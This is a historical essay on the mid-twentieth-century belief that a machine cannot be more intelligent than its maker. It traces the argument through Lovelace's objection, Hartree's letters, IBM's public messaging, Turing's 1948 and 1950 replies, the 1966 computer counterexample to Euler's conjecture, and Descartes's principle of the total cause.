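# The belief that a machine cannot exceed its maker, and how Turing's work was read as supporting it

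## What was claimed, and who believed it

In the 1940s, 1950s and early 1960s, many scientists, computer builders and journalists held that a machine could be no more intelligent than the person who designed or programmed it. The belief developed alongside the first electronic computers. Some defenders argued from the way a program works, some from theorems in mathematical logic, and some thought it obvious that a designer cannot put into a machine more than he has himself. Alan Turing (1912–1954), the British mathematician whose 1936 work supplied the theory of the general-purpose computer, rejected the belief, but others have used two of his best-known ideas to argue for it.

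### Programs and the first computers

A program is a list of instructions that a machine carries out in order. Each instruction is a small step, such as adding two numbers, copying a result to a given place, or comparing two numbers and jumping to a different point in the list if one is larger. Engineers of the period called this kind of jump a conditional transfer. It lets the course of a calculation depend on results that nobody worked out beforehand. The programmer has to spell out everything else. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, told readers of the business magazine Fortune that an ordinary program ran to thousands of instructions and that the programmer had to write the rules "in minute and comprehensive detail".

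Until the 1940s the word "computer" meant a person who did sums for a living. The US Army employed about a hundred, mostly women with college degrees, to work out firing tables for artillery. To speed up the work, it paid for an electronic machine, ENIAC, which engineers at the University of Pennsylvania finished in November 1945. It weighed 30 tons and used more than 17,000 vacuum tubes. Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, describes the press demonstration on 14 February 1946, at which the machine added 5,000 numbers in one second and then computed the path of a shell in 20 seconds. The shell would have taken 30 seconds to land, and a human computer would have needed three days to do the calculation. ENIAC's operators set up each new problem by plugging in cables and turning switches. Its successors kept the program in the same memory as the numbers, so operators could switch tasks by changing only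 the instructions.

Turing had described the principle in 1936, before anyone had built such a device. He defined an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols one at a time on a paper tape, following a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given state and symbol, which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. He then showed that one such machine is universal. If the rule table of any other machine is written in code on its tape, the universal machine follows that table step by step and produces the same output. Apart from its finite memory, an ordinary computer is a universal machine, and its program serves as the coded table.

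The "maker" of a computer can be its designer, its builder or its programmer. The programmer, not the engineers who design the machine, decides what it will calculate, and may have had no part in building it. In most of the arguments, "maker" means the programmer.

### The claim, and three meanings of "exceed"

The belief is that no machine can be more intelligent than its maker. The limit depends on the maker, so a brilliant programmer might build a brilliant machine but a dull programmer could not. Because the belief is about what is possible, the poor performance of computers in 1950 is only weak evidence for it, while a single machine more intelligent than its maker would refute it.

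The claim that machines cannot think is different from the claim that they cannot exceed their makers, but writers of the period often conflated the two. Anyone who denies that machines think at all must also deny that they think better than their makers. But a person can accept that a machine thinks, or at least behaves intelligently, and still insist that it does so only up to the level of its programmer. Nor does denying that machines think settle what they can do, since a device with no mind may still beat its inventor at chess. This makes the period's testimony hard to use, because much of the apparent support for the belief that a machine cannot exceed its maker is really a denial that machines think at all.

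In the weakest sense of "exceed", a machine exceeds its maker if it does better at some task by any means, including sheer speed. Desk calculators did this long before ENIAC. They multiplied faster and more accurately than the engineers who designed them, and nobody thought this refuted the belief. People who knew that ENIAC could compute a trajectory before the shell landed still said that a machine could not exceed its maker, so they must have meant something else.

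In 1952 W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who wrote on self-regulating machines, asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. He meant winning through better judgement rather than more calculation. One could test this by letting the machine and its designer examine the same number of positions and seeing which chose the better move. A calculator would fail this test because its only advantage over its maker is speed.

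The other candidate comes from Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, the general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She held that the Engine could not originate anything, meaning that it could not produce anything not already in its instructions. How much this rules out depends on what counts as "already in" the instructions. The product of two twelve-digit numbers is in some sense contained in the rules of multiplication, even though the person who wrote down the rules may not have known the product.

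A single writer could grant the weak sense and deny a stronger one at the same time. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had taught a computer to play checkers (draughts), did so in 1962. In a talk two decades later, *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, Samuel (1983) quoted his own words: better programs would let machines "outperform man in most forms of mental activity", and yet, to make machines that appear smarter than man, "man himself must be smarter than the machine". He called this a paradox, but it is one only if both statements use the same measure of being smart, and on the distinctions above they need not.

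### Turing's five reasons

The earliest careful inventory of such opinions comes from someone who did not share them. In 1948 Turing wrote a report, "Intelligent Machinery", for the National Physical Laboratory, the British government laboratory where he had designed a computer. He began with the reasons people had for thinking that machinery could not show intelligent behaviour, and gave five:

- (a) People are unwilling to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power. Turing thought intellectuals as prone to this as anyone else, since they had more to lose.
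- (b) Some people hold, on religious grounds, that an attempt to build such machines is impious.
- (c) The machinery in use up to about 1940 was so limited that people came to think of machines as fit only for straightforward, even repetitive, work.
- (d) Gödel's theorem and related results imply that any given machine, if it must never make a mistake, will fail to answer some mathematical questions, whereas human intelligence seems able to go on finding more powerful methods.
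- (e) If a machine does show intelligence, this is "nothing but a reflection of the intelligence of its creator".

The list mixes motives with arguments. Turing regarded the dislike of rivals and the religious objection as emotional, and did not think they needed refuting. The reason about old machinery is a generalisation from a poor sample, and electronic computers were already providing counterexamples. Gödel's theorem raises a serious issue, but the argument from it compares machines in general with people in general, so it applies equally whoever built the machine.

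Of the five, only (e) is about the maker. It is also the only one that accepts that a machine could be intelligent, or at least appear so, and disputes whose intelligence it is. Turing replied briefly that one might as well credit a teacher with his pupil's discoveries. But (e) is a claim about credit, and doesn't limit how intelligent the machine can be. To conclude that the machine can never have more intelligence than its creator, one must also assume that nothing is added between the creator's mind and the machine's behaviour. Comparing the machine to a mirror implies this without stating it, because a plain mirror never reflects more light than falls on it.

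The list is limited evidence of what people believed. Turing was reporting what he had heard and read, and he named no one who held the reflection view. The report stayed unpublished until the late 1960s, so nobody who held the view could answer his description of it. Still, he had no motive to invent an objection in an internal report, and he thought this one common enough to list alongside the objection based on Gödel's theorem.

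### The builders and the newspapers

American and British newspapers described the machines in terms that the builders denied. Martin collected 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles on ENIAC from 1946 and 1947, and found that they repeatedly used the images of a brain, a robot, a wizard and a mechanical Einstein. The Philadelphia Evening Bulletin announced a "30-Ton Electronic Brain" that "Thinks Faster than Einstein".

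The corrections began in the same issues. The War Department told reporters that ENIAC did not replace "original, creative, human thinking" and that mathematics would still need minds like Einstein's. John Mauchly, one of the machine's two inventors, told the Baltimore Sun much the same thing. In October 1946 he wrote to a high-school student that a calculating machine knows no algebra, only arithmetic, so a person must first know which arithmetical steps it should carry out. When the London Times called ENIAC an electronic brain, the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had worked with the machine, wrote in to object, and the paper ran his letter under a heading that included the words "No Substitute for Thought".

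One clipping in Martin's collection, from an American newspaper of November 1946 whose title is lost, places Turing himself among the deniers. It reports that he disapproved of the notion that the machine could be a complete substitute for the human brain, and that he said the fashion for decrying human reason "is a path which leads straight to Nazism". Martin takes the attribution at face value, but it is doubtful. The remark fits badly with the report Turing wrote less than two years later and very well with Hartree's letter to The Times, which appeared the same month, so a reporter may have confused the two men.

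Paul Armer headed the computing department of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then worked mainly for the US Air Force. In 1960 he surveyed the arguments over machine intelligence in a paper called "Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines". By his account, when newspapers began to write about "giant brains", computer builders, himself included, rushed to deny that the machines thought. He quoted an author who was still calling the computer an accurate "moron" in 1958. Armer believed this reaction came partly from fear of a rival, which is Turing's reason (a). His paper reviews arguments and doesn't count how many people held each view. He wrote it to win a better hearing for research on intelligent machines, so he had a reason to make the opposition look emotional, but his admission that he joined in the denials is harder to discount.

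The builders' claim continued to appear in print for fifteen years. It is in the titles of Science News' *Electronic Brains Must Be Told What to Think* (1949), *Man Superior to Machine* (1957) and *Electronic Computers Are Not “Think” Machines* (1961). In Britain, the Daily Mail sent a reporter to see IBM's 701 computer translate sentences into English. Barber (1954) described a machine that could "think 20,000 times faster than any man", and a sub-heading lower on the page added that it had to have instructions. A reader could conclude both that the machine was faster than any human being and that it could do nothing without human instructions.

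Howard Aiken, who designed Harvard's large calculators, was the most prominent of the sceptics. A picture caption in The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950) describes him as "infuriated" by the suggestion that a computer can think. Time's *The Thinking Machine*, published in January of the same year, gave a milder version of his opinion. It reported that other opponents of thinking machines dismissed computers as tools "that do only what they are told", but that Aiken granted them, at least in rudimentary form, every attribute of human thought except imagination. The imagination he denied them is close to the power to originate, which Lovelace had also denied them.

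By 1964 the journalist's version had moved closer to the belief that a machine cannot exceed its maker. After describing how a program works, Burck concluded that a machine's performance ultimately depends "on the intelligence or even genius of its preceptor", meaning the programmer. He thought that teaching a computer to write like Shakespeare might take more talent than Shakespeare had. He drew this limit from a description of programming as it was done at the time, with every rule written by hand.

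### What IBM told the public

According to a popular story, the computer industry, and IBM in particular, taught the public to think of computers as obedient idiots because talk of machine intelligence was bad for sales. In the version told in IT Jungle (2014), a trade publication, Nathaniel Rochester, chief engineer of the 701, returned from the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College, where the term "artificial intelligence" debuted, with news that frightened the company's customers. The column cites no source for this. It also attributes to the Dartmouth participants a prediction that machines would do any work a man can do within 20 years, which Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, published in a 1965 book.

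The fear that historians have documented is that computers would take people's jobs. Mangrum's *What if computer history were a romantic comedy?* (2025) quotes Martin Campbell-Kelly and William Aspray as saying that IBM's head, Thomas J. Watson Sr., insisted on the name "calculator" for an early machine because a "computer" had always been a person, and the word would make people think of unemployment. In 2000 Charles Yood, then a doctoral student at Penn State, went through IBM's archives and found boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases about the threatening "giant brain". Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* reports his conclusion that the business-machine industry had to run a full-scale publicity campaign, including testimony before Congress, against the idea that the electronic brain would destroy jobs. A company can calm a clerk's fear of a machine that outperforms him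 at payroll without taking any view on whether a machine could be brighter than its programmer.

Two magazine pieces come closer to this belief. In a photo caption, The Saturday Evening Post wrote that Watson "reassures us that machines won't replace mortal scientists". Five years later, in March 1955, Time's *The Brain Builders* described the plan of his son, Thomas J. Watson Jr., to hand routine office work to computers and so free people for "a function beyond the capabilities of the machine: creative thought". That wording is Time's. In the magazine's quotations from him, Watson Jr. talks about drudgery and about putting "horsepower behind office hands". But IBM liked the piece enough to commission a reprint of the issue, which came with a letter from Watson Jr. to employees, according to History of Information. The company was at least willing to have the sentence about creative thought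 circulate under its name.

IBM both discouraged and supported its own researchers' work on artificial intelligence. Samuel recalled that the company "did not take kindly" to an engineer wasting its time on checkers, so he did much of the work in his own hours. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) mentions an internal report of about 1960 that strongly opposed broad support for artificial intelligence. But IBM staff attended the Dartmouth meeting and did some of the first research in the field, and work on checkers and chess continued after the internal report. According to the Centre for Computing History's *Arthur Lee Samuel*, when Samuel's program was ready to show, Watson Sr. remarked that the demonstration would raise IBM's share price by 15 points, and it did. A company anxious to hide a clever machine would be unlikely to demonstrate one to please its shareholders.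 The record supports only the conclusion that IBM reassured people about their jobs and claimed creativity for human beings. In none of these statements did it claim that a machine could not exceed its maker's intelligence.

The 1957 Hollywood film *Desk Set* offered the same comfort. An engineer installs a computer in a broadcasting company's research library, the computer mistakenly fires the whole staff, and the head librarian fixes it with a hairpin. Ensmenger (2010), in *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*, takes the film's message to be that computers are "useful but dimwitted servants, and unlikely masters". He adds that many office workers in the audience had real reason to worry.

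### The people who disagreed

The opposite opinion, that machines could surpass their makers, was older than the electronic computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then farming sheep in New Zealand, sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines", arguing that people were creating their own successors. He returned to the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants have destroyed most of their machinery after a scholar persuaded them that it would evolve past them. Butler was a satirist, and it is hard to say how seriously he meant the argument. He imagined machines improving over generations as people kept the better ones and built on them, a process in which no single designer needs to be as clever as the end product.

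By 1950 the disagreement was public. History of Information's *Artzybasheff Anthropomorphizes the Harvard Mark III* describes the cover of Time's January issue, which showed Harvard's Mark III calculator as a naval officer above the question "Can Man Build a Superman?" The magazine divided the experts into conservatives, led by Aiken, and "machine-radicals". The radicals argued that computers should count as thinking because they compare the figures fed into them with figures they have stored, just as a brain judges present information in the light of past experience. In the same article, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch suggested sardonically that human brains had been shrinking since Cro-Magnon times because society left individuals with less need for them. The article also asked whether machines might one day rule. The Saturday Evening Post contrasted Aiken with Norbert Wiener of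 MIT, who saw a "startling similarity" between the machines and the brain.

The most pointed remark of that year came from Claude Shannon, the Bell Laboratories mathematician who founded information theory. In the February 1950 issue of Scientific American, he explained how to set up a computer to play a fairly good game of chess. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) includes his remark that under some circumstances the machine "might well defeat the program designer". He added that a sufficiently annoyed designer could always weaken its play by changing the program, and that the machine's main weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes.

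Shannon's sentence contradicts the belief if exceeding one's maker means outperforming him. It probably does not contradict any stronger version, because a machine that wins by examining far more positions than its designer can is doing what a desk calculator does, in a more impressive subject. His point about the nettled designer is weaker than it first appears, since being able to cripple an opponent does not prove that one is the better player. His remark about learning matters more. It identified what the machine lacked, and a machine that changed its play with experience would be harder to describe as a mirror of its designer.

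Later dissenters went well beyond chess. Burck's article gives as much room to the optimists as to Samuel. Samuel argued in it that man, "as the great originator" in Burck's paraphrase, would stay on top. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology replied that a human being is programmed too, by genes at birth and by experience afterwards, and is no less determinate than a computer. Marvin Minsky of MIT expected computers to be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years, though he conceded that very smart men would have to work very long hours first. Burck found that these researchers disagreed "widely and acrimoniously" about what they expected to achieve and even about what they had already achieved.

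### How general the belief was

Nobody seems to have polled scientists or engineers on the question at the time. The surviving evidence consists of statements, mostly from people with interests to protect: builders embarrassed by the headlines, a manufacturer with nervous customers, and researchers who wanted money.

Some survey evidence suggests that many in the general public thought machines could exceed people, even if the builders had set out to teach them that computers were morons. Martin reports polls from 1963, 1971, 1981 and 1991 in which a significant number of Americans agreed that computers can think as a human being thinks, that there is no limit to what they can do, and that they make one feel "machines can be smarter than people". She blames the newspapers of 1946. Natale and Ballatore, in *Imagining the thinking machine* (2021), likewise find that a powerful myth that a thinking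 machine was on its way accompanied the rise of artificial intelligence from the 1950s to the early 1970s.

Some writers, however, thought they were attacking an orthodoxy. In Life magazine, Darrach (1970) contrasted a robot that could plan its own movements with "the soothing conventional view" that a computer is a glorified abacus and no challenge to the human monopoly of reason. He had reason to exaggerate this consensus, because overturning it made his story more sensational, but he evidently expected his readers to recognise it. Ten years earlier, Armer had described the same attitude among his own colleagues.

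Many of the people who built, sold and explained computers between 1946 and the early 1960s, quite possibly most of them, denied that computers think. There is much less evidence that people held the narrower belief that a machine cannot exceed its maker. Turing reported it in 1948 without naming anyone who held it, Samuel endorsed it under his own name in 1962, and Burck relayed it to the readers of Fortune in 1964. More people probably held it than wrote it down, since anyone who says that a machine does only what it is told is already close to believing it.

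## The argument that a machine does only what it is told

The saying that a machine does only what it is told is a century older than the electronic computer. Its classic version comes from Ada Lovelace, and both Turing and his opponents quoted her.

### What Lovelace wrote

In 1843 Lovelace published an English translation of an article about Babbage's Analytical Engine by Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer from Turin, and added her own *Notes by the Translator*. She began the last note by warning against exaggerated ideas of the Engine's powers. The Engine, she wrote, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", though it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". It could follow mathematical analysis but could not anticipate new truths, and its purpose was to help people use "what we are already acquainted with".

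Lovelace used "order" to mean instructing the Engine with punched cards, like those that controlled the pattern in a Jacquard loom. The cards would fix which operations the Engine carried out and in what sequence, and the user would supply the numbers separately. Whoever prepared the cards had to know the method, but did not need to know the answer or to have worked through the calculation himself. Lovelace made this point twice. She thought it a great advantage over Babbage's earlier Difference Engine, which could only add and needed a person to calculate its starting values.

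She expected the Analytical Engine to reach results that human calculators could not reach in practice. Her example was the motion of the Moon, for which astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients. They disagreed on the sign of fourteen of these and agreed exactly on only 101 of the rest. She also supposed that, if someone could express the rules of harmony in a suitable form, the Engine "might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music".

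The limit she set was therefore on methods. She wrote that the Engine's powers are "co-extensive with our knowledge of the laws of analysis", where "our" refers to people in general. Her remark does not limit a machine to the level of the particular person who programs it. A clerk who punched cards from a textbook would be giving the Engine methods discovered by abler people, and the results could easily go beyond anything he understood.

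Lovelace was also describing a single design, and made no claim about every machine that might be built later. In the same note she warned that people who discover they have overrated an invention tend to then undervalue it. In a footnote to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing observed that her sentence about what the Engine can be ordered to do does not contain the word "only". He was right about the wording, but she did mean to set a limit on the Engine, since she also wrote that it originates nothing.

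### Hartree's letter and his book

Douglas Hartree, a physicist who had worked with ENIAC, formed the same opinion as Ada Lovelace before he came across hers. In a letter printed in The Times on 7 November 1946, he objected to the term "electronic brain", arguing mainly that the machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do by the operators" (quoted in Bernardo Gonçalves, *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, 2024).

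On the same day, The Daily Telegraph reported interviews with Hartree and Turing about the ACE, the computer that Turing was designing at the National Physical Laboratory. Gonçalves compares their answers in *Can machines think?*. Hartree said that the machine would always require a great deal of thought from its operator. Turing looked forward to a day, perhaps 30 years off, when people could question the machine as easily as they question one another. The American clipping has Turing warning of a path that "leads straight to Nazism", but the Telegraph attributes this remark to Hartree, so the American paper had evidently confused the two.

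Hartree made his case more fully in his book *Calculating Instruments and Machines* (1949). He complained that the term "electronic brain" would suggest to a layman that the equipment could think for itself, "whereas this is just what it cannot do". He held that the designer and the operator had to do all the thinking beforehand, even where the instructions involved "judgment", by which he presumably meant the conditional transfer. He quoted Lovelace, whose notes he had found after writing to The Times. But he added that none of this ruled out equipment that could acquire something like a conditioned reflex, and so learn. He called whether anyone could build it "a stimulating and exciting question".

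In *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, Gonçalves treats these exchanges as part of a dispute that ran from 1946 to 1951. In this account, Hartree valued the computer for its unprecedented speed and looked for its uses in physics, logistics, energy and warfare, while Turing looked to biology and cognition and thought that machines could outperform people intellectually.

Turing answered this argument in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947. He granted that a machine that departs from its instructions has made a mistake, and that people had so far given computers only jobs that they had thought out in detail. He then asked, "But is it necessary that they should always be used in such a manner?" He wanted a machine that could learn from experience, and thought that letting it alter its own instructions would provide the mechanism.

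Gonçalves finds no mention of learning in Turing's writing on machine intelligence before November 1946, and concludes that Hartree's challenge helped turn Turing towards the subject. The dates fit, but they are most of the evidence. In about the same month, Turing wrote to the psychiatrist Ashby about going beyond reflexes, and that correspondence could have had the same effect.

Turing and Hartree disagreed less in print than the word "dispute" suggests. In 1950 Turing quoted Hartree's remark about learning and said he was "in thorough agreement" with it. He did not mention a blunter sentence, on the same page of Hartree's book, about what the machines cannot do.

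### From instructions to results

Neither Lovelace nor Hartree, in these passages, concluded that a machine cannot be more intelligent than its maker. To get there from what they wrote, one needs an argument like this:

1. A machine carries out its instructions and does nothing else.
2. Its maker, here the programmer, wrote the instructions.
3. So nothing in the machine's output goes beyond what the maker knew.
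4. So the machine cannot be more intelligent than its maker.

Machines carry out their instructions unless they break down, but they don't necessarily do what the programmer wanted. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which a part fails, from errors of conclusion, in which a working machine prints something false because its instructions lead it to do so. It was also roughly true in 1950 that the programmer knew the instructions, since he wrote them all himself.

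The argument wrongly assumes that anyone who knows a machine's instructions also knows every result they will produce. A child who has learned long division knows how to divide whole numbers, but still has to work out 987,654 divided by 321. Chess players know the rules of the game, but none of them knows whether White can always force a win.

Turing's 1950 paper contains a small example, though he used it to compare random with systematic searching. Suppose someone wants a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. He can start at 51 and try each number until he reaches 81, which works because 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. Whoever writes the instruction knows exactly what would count as an answer, but he has to run the search, in his head or on a machine, to find it.

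In 1966 a search of this kind settled a much older question. Three cubes can add up to a cube, as in 3³ + 4³ + 5³ = 6³, but two cannot. The eighteenth-century Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler conjectured that the pattern continues: for any n greater than 2, it takes at least n nth powers to add up to another nth power. If he was right, no four fifth powers could add up to a fifth power. L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin set a computer, a CDC 6600, to look for four that did. A direct search for them can be very simple. The machine takes four whole numbers, adds their fifth powers, checks whether the total is itself a fifth power, and if it is not, moves on to the next four. Their published report, two sentences long, gave this result:

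27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Both sides come to 61,917,364,224, which anyone can check with pencil and paper. Finding the numbers is much harder. There are about 18 million ways to choose four whole numbers from 1 to 143, allowing repeats, and testing one set a minute without sleeping would take a person about 35 years. Lander and Parkin had ordered and understood every step, but neither they nor anyone else had known the answer, and Euler's conjecture had stood for nearly two centuries.

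A defender of the argument can reply that the answer was already in the instructions, because it follows from them, and that Lander and Parkin could have found it themselves given enough time and paper. They could have, but in the same sense a patient person can carry out any program by hand. Turing explained the digital computer as a machine intended to do whatever a human clerk could do by following fixed rules. Someone who wrote a program that played chess far better than he did could work through it with pencil and paper and arrive, years later, at the same excellent moves. Since the maker of any program, good or bad, could have worked out its results this way, being able to do so doesn't limit how good the program can be.

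The CDC 6600 beat its programmers through speed alone, as a desk calculator does, and nobody would credit it with better judgement than theirs. The equation therefore refutes the claim that a machine's output cannot go beyond what its maker knew, but it does not show whether a machine can outplay its maker in Ashby's sense.

### Turing's replies in 1950

Turing listed "Lady Lovelace's Objection" among nine opinions opposed to his own. He replied first that Lovelace's evidence gave her no reason to think the Analytical Engine could learn or think for itself, but that the Engine might have had the capacity anyway. Babbage's design was universal in the sense of Turing's 1936 paper. If some machine that works in distinct steps can learn, then an Analytical Engine with enough storage and speed could learn too, by running a program that imitates that machine. A sceptic could deny that any such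 machine can learn, but would need a reason other than the Engine's obedience to its cards, since the imitating program consists entirely of orders.

Turing next considered the saying that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked who could be certain that his own original work had not just grown from a "seed planted in him by teaching" or come from applying well-known principles. This doubt applies to people as well as machines, but it does not establish that either originates anything.

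Turing thought a better version of the objection was that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." This happened, he explained, because he often did not calculate what the machine would do, or calculated carelessly. He might suppose, for instance, that the voltage at one point ought to be the same as at another, and forget the assumption by the time the experiment was over.

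He then explained why people believe that machines cannot surprise us. He wrote that philosophers and mathematicians in particular assume that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once. This assumption is often useful, but it is false. Anyone who makes it will naturally suppose that there is "no virtue in the mere working out of consequences". This is his best reply, because it identifies what someone must assume to get from knowing the instructions to knowing the results. For example, Lander and Parkin's search produced consequences that no one had seen. More time would not always solve the problem, since Turing's 1936 results imply that no single method can predict the outcome of every program.

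In answer to a different objection, Turing described a small program of his own that used only 1,000 units of storage on the computer at Manchester University. Given a sixteen-figure number, the program replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone who saw only the numbers to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number not yet tried. He had the program and could have worked out any reply himself, but the case shows that a fully determined machine needs little complexity to be unpredictable in practice.

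### Surprise and origination

In *Computing machinery, surprises and originality* (2021), Sylvie Delacroix, a professor of law and ethics, argues that Turing changed the subject. Lovelace denied that the Engine could originate anything, but Turing answered a question about whether computers could surprise him. Delacroix considers such surprises trivial, since people with limited memories fail to anticipate things all the time. Even a surprise deep enough to count as wonder can come from something that isn't original, such as a rainbow.

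Delacroix also separates two kinds of autonomy. A pupil who has mastered long division has operational autonomy in it. Creative autonomy requires the ability to interpret a set of expectations and make them one's own, and she holds that only this allows anyone to originate something. Her test case is "move 37" by AlphaGo, a computer program for the board game Go. No expert had anticipated the move's value, and experts had to reconsider their understanding of the game because of it. Delacroix calls the move generative but not original. It was one of the many moves that the rules allow, and in her view AlphaGo needed only operational autonomy to find it.

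She is right about surprise. Turing foresaw part of the difficulty. He expected a critic to say that the surprise came from Turing's own "creative mental act" and reflected no credit on the machine. He answered that finding anything surprising takes such an act, whether the surprise comes from a man, a book or a machine. That is a fair reply to someone who counts the surprise against the machine, but it gives no reason to count it in the machine's favour.

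Her argument about AlphaGo is easier to answer. Every move that a human master has played was also one of the moves that the rules allow. If the master's move was original and AlphaGo's was not, the difference must lie in how each player arrived at it, so no move, however good, could prove that a machine had originated something. Machines may originate nothing in this sense, but a machine without creative autonomy could still beat its maker at every game they tried.

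To originate could instead mean to produce something that was not in the instructions. Nobody had written the equation of 1966 into the program, but it followed from the program. If whatever follows from the instructions counts as already in them, no machine that works from fixed instructions and fixed data originates anything. By the same standard, neither does a mathematician who deduces a theorem from axioms, yet few people would deny that mathematicians make discoveries.

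### Machines told to learn

Learning answers Lovelace's objection better than surprise does, because a machine that learns takes in material that its programmer did not supply. Turing returned to her objection in the last section of his paper with two comparisons. An idea put into a machine might produce a brief response that dies away, as when a hammer strikes a piano string. Or the machine might be like an atomic pile, where a neutron entering from outside causes a disturbance that fades if the pile is below a certain size and grows without further help if the pile is larger. Turing thought that most human minds were like the smaller pile, but that in a few a single idea could give rise to a whole theory, and he asked whether anyone could make a machine that did the same. He called this one of his "recitations tending to produce belief", and did not present it as an argument.

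Turing proposed programming something like a child's mind and then educating it. He estimated that he could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so about sixty people would have to work steadily for fifty years, discarding nothing, to write by hand a program that could carry on a conversation. A child machine would start with much less built in. A punishment signal would make it less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal would make it more likely. Turing had built one such machine and taught it a few things, though he admitted his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

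The idea of a learning machine seems paradoxical, because if a machine's rules describe how it will react whatever happens to it, it is hard to see how learning could change them. Turing replied that the rules governing learning stay fixed, while the rules that learning changes are more limited and hold only for a time. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because it stays in force while Congress changes the laws under it.

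A learning machine obeys its instructions as strictly as any other machine, but its behaviour also depends on its history. Turing wrote that its teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on ...". In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer struggles to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Given this contrast, Turing wrote, the view that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do "appears strange". Even on the strict reading of "in the instructions", the learning machine's eventual behaviour was not in them, because it follows only from the instructions and the experience together.

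Learning also bears on the limit that Lovelace actually set, that people must know a method before they can order a machine to use it. Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher who debated with Turing at Manchester in 1949, stated the limit more generally. Gonçalves quotes him as saying that machines can perform all the arts "to the extent to which the rules of the art can be specified". Polanyi used this to dismiss chess as a test of intelligence, since people can specify its rules. But people have many skills whose rules they cannot specify. Most people recognise a friend's face at once, for example, but could not write down how they do it. A programmer who cannot write down the rules of a skill cannot order a machine to perform it, but may be able to order the machine to practise and keep whatever works. In 1950 this was still mostly a plan, supported by one small experiment.

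Paul Armer of RAND gave the shortest version of the reply in his 1960 survey. He called the opposing view the "obedient slave" argument. He did not deny that computers do what people tell them to do, but answered that nobody had shown the limit of what people can tell them to do, and that people might tell them to learn.

Armer rightly puts the burden of proof on those who claim a limit. The statement that a machine does only what it is told sets no limit until someone names a task and shows that no instructions could lead a machine to perform it. Armer had not shown that suitable instructions for intelligence exist, and in 1960 he had few working examples to point to. The best was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which improved with practice, but Samuel himself argued that same year that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in.

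## The argument that a designer cannot put in more than he has

Samuel's remark that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in rests on the much older idea that a cause cannot give what it does not have. On this view, a designer cannot give a machine more intelligence than he has, however it is built or programmed.

### Descartes and the total cause

The French philosopher René Descartes gave the idea its classic form in his *Meditations* (1641). He thought it obvious that there must be "at least as much reality" in the "efficient and total cause" of a thing as in the thing itself, since an effect could get its reality only from its cause. An efficient cause is whatever brings something about, as a sculptor brings about a statue. Descartes used the principle to argue that God exists. He reasoned that he had an idea of an infinitely perfect being and was too imperfect to have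 produced that idea himself, so such a being must have put it in him.

In *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), Descartes asked how someone might come by the idea of a very intricate machine. The person might have seen one that somebody else built, studied mechanics closely, or been ingenious enough to think it up. Descartes held that in every case the cause of the idea must really contain all the intricacy that the idea only represents.

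A defender of the belief that a machine cannot exceed its maker could argue from this principle as follows:

1. An effect contains no more than its total cause.
2. This holds for intelligence.
3. The designer is the total cause of his machine's intelligence.
4. So the machine has no more intelligence than its designer.

Descartes did not argue this way, since he thought that no machine could reason. His principle also does not extend easily to intelligence, because he was ranking kinds of being. On his scale an infinite substance has more reality than a finite one, and a finite substance has more than its qualities. A clever man and a dull man are both finite substances, so they have the same rank.

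Everyday causes also seem to break the rule. A spark can burn down a forest, and parents of ordinary ability sometimes have brilliant children. Descartes's first critics gave the example of flies. Like many people then, they believed that sun, rain and earth, which are lifeless, could produce them. Descartes replied in part that if flies had some perfection that lifeless things lack, then sun, rain and earth were not their total cause.

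The same reply works for the forest, where the timber supplied nearly all the energy. It works for every counterexample, so nothing could refute the principle. But each time defenders use it, they have to admit that the most obvious cause was not the only one. If a machine turned out to be cleverer than its designer, the principle would imply only that something else had contributed. The argument therefore depends on its third premise, that only the designer contributes.

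### Sayers's machines and Turing's pupil

In his 1948 report Turing quoted the detective novelist Dorothy L. Sayers, who thought that machines contribute nothing of their own. In *The Mind of the Maker* (1941) she criticised the picture of a God who built the universe and then left it to run. She found the comparison of the universe to a machine obscure, because "we have no experience of machines that produce variety of their own accord". She thought a machine does the same thing over and over for as long as it keeps going.

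Turing quoted Sayers to illustrate his reason (c), about the limited machinery in use before 1940. He replied that electronic machines could already go through immense numbers of operations without repeating themselves, and he estimated about 10^60,000 for the ACE, his own design. He presumably calculated this from the size of its memory. A store of 200,000 binary digits can be in 2^200,000 different states, which is roughly 10^60,000, and a machine need not repeat itself until it returns to an earlier state. This answers what Sayers wrote about repetition. But a machine that counts upwards from one never repeats itself either, so Turing's figure does not show that machines can produce valuable variety.

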